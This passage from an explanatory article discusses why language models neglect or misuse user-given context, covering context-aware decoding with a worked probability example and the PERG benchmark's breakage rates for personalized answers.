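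Ordinary style rules can do similar damage. When the researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B to skip openings such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113, and a judge found the answers 40% less comprehensive. A printer maker with rules about tone and format could therefore have the model solve the user's problem first and apply the rules in a second pass. A user can do the same by asking for the solution and then for a shorter version. Writing a second answer takes extra time, and if the first answer is the router list, a second pass that changes only the style won't fix it.

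### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method that changes how a model picks each word. A program runs the model with and without the context, then favours words that the context makes likelier:

new probability ∝ p(word with context) × [p(word with context) / p(word without context)]^α

The number α sets the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the assistant has written "First, restart the" and is choosing between two words. The context is the user's report about the restart and the laptop, and the probabilities are invented.

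| Next word | Without the context | With the context | With α = 0.5 | With α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| router | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| printer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

At α = 1, "router" gets 0.6 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.45 and "printer" gets 0.4 × (0.4/0.2) = 0.80. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives the last column. The user's details had made "printer" more likely, but still less likely than "router". The formula increases the effect of those details enough to put "printer" ahead.

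The method worked well on older models. In one test, models had to give a proverb an unusual ending, such as "Better late than early." LLaMA 30B gave the requested ending 25.8% of the time with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with the new method. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used a related technique from image generation. In a test with the assistant GPT4All, people preferred the answers produced with this technique 75% of the time.

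Newer results are much worse. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), Jiang, Wu and colleagues tested context-aware decoding at α = 1 on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over five sets of questions, fell for every model. The smallest drop was from 42.2% to 28.0%, for Llama 2 13B, and the largest was from 45.0% to 13.4%, for Qwen2.5-7B.

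The formula amplifies every effect of the context, including its effect on when the model stops writing. Qwen2.5-7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", while Llama 3 8B kept writing after giving the right answer. Jiang and colleagues also built a version that decides at each word whether to strengthen or weaken the context's influence. That version roughly matched ordinary decoding on three of the models and beat it on Llama 3 8B.

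Even these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the studies here tests the method on a current leading model. The method needs the model's word probabilities, so users of most commercial assistants couldn't apply it. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that it also doubles the computation. For the router message, a program would first have to separate the user's facts from the question, which requires knowing which facts matter.

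### Using context that should be left out

Making a model rely more on its context can also make it use details that should have no effect. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a test called PERG to measure one form of this error. They gave 14 models multiple-choice questions with and without a user preference, such as one for concise explanations. The preference may change how the model explains its answer, but not which option is correct.

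A model's "breakage rate" is the share of questions it gets right without the preference and wrong with it. The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. A preference for brevity, for example, sometimes cut out reasoning steps the model needed. In the router example, the same preference might lead an assistant to tell the user to make the printer forget the network but leave out the step of rejoining it.

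Some of these errors may be due to format. Models given a preference more often failed to name one of the lettered options, which counted as a wrong answer. A few answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again.

Asking the models to reason step by step or criticise their own answers had mixed results. It worked better to have the model answer without seeing the preference, then edit the answer to suit the user in a second pass. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced breakage from 5.6% to 1.1% with a relevant preference, and from 5.5% to 1.2% with an irrelevant one. But developers should still include any user facts that determine the answer in the first pass, and save only style preferences for the second. If the first pass leaves out the working laptop, the model will probably produce the router list, and light editing won't turn that into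 advice about the printer.

### Measuring both errors together

Okite and colleagues also combine the two errors into one rate. They take the questions that a model answers correctly without a preference, add a relevant preference, and count how often the model then answers incorrectly or fails to follow the preference. With two passes, this rate fell from 9.0% to 6.5% for the large Llama model and from 12.6% to 6.8% for Gemma-2-9B.

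A developer can apply the same idea to facts by adding one more version to the paired requests described earlier, with a detail that shouldn't affect the advice, such as the printer having been a birthday present. The assistant passes only if its advice changes with the decisive fact and stays the same with the irrelevant one.

The developer should report the two errors separately as well as the combined figure, because the total can stay the same while the assistant's behavior changes. Suppose an assistant neglects a decisive fact in 12 of 100 requests and is swayed by an irrelevant one in 8, with both errors in 3 of them. It fails 17 requests in all. If a new setting changes those counts to 6 and 14, again with 3 in common, it still fails 17. For printer support, that could be an improvement if the 14 are mostly stray remarks about birthdays, which waste less of the user's time than restarting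 the printer again.
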